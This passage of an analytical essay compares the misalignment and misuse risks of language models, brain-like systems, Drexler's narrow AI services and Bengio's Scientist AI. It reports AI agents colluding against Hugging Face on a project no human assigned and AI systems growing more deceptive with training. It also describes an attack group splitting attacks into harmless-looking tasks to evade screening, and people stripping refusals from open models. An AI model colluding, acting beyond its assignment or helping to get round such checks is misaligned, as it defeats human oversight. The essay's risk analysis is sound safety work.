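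Greenblatt makes a different objection. He expects progress to be continuous, because people will have a worse version of this kind of AGI before they have a full one. He also thinks many safety techniques would carry over, including training on human feedback, examining a network's internal workings, and controlling an untrusted AI. If he is right, people would have some time to adapt these techniques while the systems were still weak.

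Byrnes replies that a gradual transition needs some obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* about one candidate, the long series of small improvements that people credit with making language models more efficient. He argues, without offering a test, that this story is somewhat misleading and that the true part comes from language models' dependence on data and computation, which brain-like systems would not share.

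Byrnes's claim that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm looks less secure than it did in June 2025. His example of something they could not do was found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later did nothing on that scale, but they worked together for days on a project that no human had assigned. If language models reach AGI first, brain-like systems may not arrive in the unprepared world that Byrnes describes. He answers that language models that capable would invent brain-like systems themselves.

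### Collections of narrow services

Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues a goal. These services are a collection of systems that each perform some task and together can do almost anything. One service would develop new services. A city that needed software to predict floods could order it from this service, just as it might now hire a company. AI could then improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself.

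Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A translation service could become far better than any human translator and still not need power, because its task ends when the text is translated. He argued that even a large design project divides into tasks like this. For a new bridge, one service might survey the ground, another propose designs, and several more look for faults in them, while people choose between the options.

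A narrow service could have several features that Bengio and colleagues list as ways to reduce risk, such as specialised knowledge, a limited range of actions and a short planning horizon. But Drexler did not claim that services would solve the problem of controlling AGI agents. He also thought researchers needed to study how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services.

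Drexler counted misuse among the risks of his proposal, warning that AI services could empower bad actors, lead to disruptive and addictive products, and help people build dangerous agents. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report on Slate Star Codex in 2019, thought Drexler was more concerned about misuse than about faults in the services themselves. Alexander's *Book Review* gives criminals, enemy armies and an infinitely addictive version of Facebook as examples. He noticed, however, that Drexler wrote little about them and seemed to hope that the usual institutions would cope, or that well-meaning people with equally good services would stop those who misused them. These defenses are more likely to work against fraud than against a pandemic.

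At equal capability, a malicious person could probably do about as much harm with services as with a language agent. The AI development service would be especially useful, because it could build tools that no existing supplier offered. A group that split its attacks into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did, could send each task to a different supplier, so no supplier would see the whole plan.

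Services would make some safeguards easier, though. A supplier could strictly vet customers for a virus-design service without inconveniencing anybody who only wanted a translation.

### Whether services would stay separate

Customers may prefer agents to services, and connecting a planner, a programmer and a web browser into an agent that pursues a goal by itself would not be hard. The online discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* takes its title from this objection. One contributor replies that anybody who had aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents, whatever the components, so the danger is not specific to tools. The contributor also quotes Drexler's later statement that, in his model, dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

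The contributor is right that people can build agents out of language models too. But this means services reduce misalignment risk only while people keep them separate, and language model developers have had strong commercial reasons to combine them.

Specialised AI services exist, but a single language model can now translate, summarise and write programs. Many services that appear separate are therefore the same general system used for different tasks, and they share its flaws.

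Drexler also argued that it would be easy to prevent collusion between superintelligent question-answering systems. The joint attack on Hugging Face by supposedly isolated agents counts somewhat against this. However, those were general agents from one company, and Drexler was describing question-answering systems under conditions meant to disrupt cooperation.

### A Scientist AI that predicts but does not act

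Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories to explain observed data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

A Scientist AI differs from a base language model, although both predict without acting. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a base model may repeat the claim because it is a likely continuation of the text. A Scientist AI should instead explain why people make the claim and give it a low probability of being true. Bengio and colleagues want the system to explain human behaviour without imitating it, since people sometimes deceive one another and fight to preserve themselves.

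They suggest it could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, help researchers build smarter AI more safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and allow the action only if that probability was below some limit.

That limit is hard to set because small risks add up over many actions. Suppose an operator blocks any action with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that took a million actions, each just under the limit, would cause nearly 100 serious harms on average. The limit therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent takes, and the guardrail has to evaluate whole plans as well as single steps.

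A predictor could still influence the world through its answers. If voters believed its forecast of an election, the forecast might help the predicted candidate win. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. They would also fix its training objective independently of what happens in the real world, so that it gains nothing from changing events to match its forecasts. A second copy of the system could withhold answers that would have harmful effects.

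Their boldest claim is that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computation. Its training objective has a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities, and more computation brings the system closer to it. They cite experiments in which existing AI systems instead became more prone to misalignment and deception as developers trained them with more computation.

But the guarantee applies only in the limit, and Bengio and colleagues accept that reaching that limit might take very large resources. A real system would be an approximation, and nobody knows how dangerous its remaining errors would be. More computation would not supply missing data, so even a perfectly trained system could be very unsure whether an unfamiliar action was harmful.

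### Turning the Scientist AI into an agent

Bengio and colleagues say that their design is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, and that misuse needs further measures. A malicious person could ask the system what to do next to build a new weapon, carry out the step, report what happened and ask again. If he wrote a program to do this for him, he would have an agent. They warn that such an agent could escape human control, so misuse could bring back the misalignment risk that the design was meant to remove.

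The predictor's accurate probabilities would make this worse. GTG-1002 had to check Claude's claims for errors, but an attacker using the predictor could learn which step was most likely to fail, and so might need less expertise.

Bengio and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail on its own use, security measures could restrict who can access it, and laws could punish or prevent dangerous uses. The guardrail might be good at recognising a weapons project, because it would estimate the consequences of an answer rather than relying only on suspicious words. These protections work best while the developer controls the system, because someone with a stolen copy could remove the guardrail and still use the predictor.

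Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which is that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous AI. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if a safer system provides many of the same benefits.

So far the proposal rests on argument. Their paper makes its case without equations and sets out a research plan. The Singapore Consensus lists the idea among its research priorities, which shows that other researchers take it seriously but does not test it.

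### Which alternatives fit the claim

The table compares the systems at equal capability. "Measured" means somebody has observed the effect, "argued" means the judgement depends on reasoning about systems nobody has built, and "unknown" means there is too little observation or reasoning to judge.

| System | Misalignment | Ease of malicious use | Spread | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Some failures (measured); rate in far more capable models (unknown) | Plain instructions are enough for some hacking (measured) | Open models follow within months (measured) | Screening helps on hosted models, and people can strip refusals from open ones (measured) |
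| Game-trained agents | Reward failures in small worlds (measured); higher risk than language models (argued) | Harder for novices (argued) | Unknown | A fixed menu of goals (argued) |
| Brain-like systems | Higher risk (argued) | Hard until somebody solves alignment, then easy for anyone who can train one (argued) | Much wider (argued, from a guess about hardware) | Secrecy, for a few months (argued); a safe reward function (unknown) |
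| Narrow services | Lower risk in each service (argued); in the whole collection (unknown) | About as easy (argued) | Unknown | Separate checks for dangerous services (argued) |
| Scientist AI | Lower risk while it only predicts (argued) | Easy to question, with some extra work to make it act (argued) | Unknown | Guardrails while the developer controls it (argued) |

The comparison with game-trained agents supports the claim that language models carry less misalignment risk but more misuse risk. A language model starts with more information about what people want, and a malicious novice can direct it by typing. The comparison supports the claim less strongly if developers add a language model to the game-trained agent so that customers can talk to it.

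Only the misalignment part of the claim fits brain-like systems. If Byrnes is right about computing power, language models could also carry less misuse risk, because far fewer people can train them than could train brain-like systems. If he is wrong and brain-like systems need large data centres, they would be more like game-trained agents, and the whole claim might hold for them too.

Narrow services would probably have lower misalignment risk than a general language agent as long as they stayed separate, but malicious people could use them for much the same purposes.

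The misalignment comparison reverses for the Scientist AI. A language agent would have the higher misalignment risk, because it has goals to pursue and a pure predictor is supposed to have none. The agent would also be somewhat easier to misuse, because it can carry out a plan as well as describe one. Choosing language models over the Scientist AI could therefore mean accepting more of both risks, unless users routinely turned the predictor into an agent.
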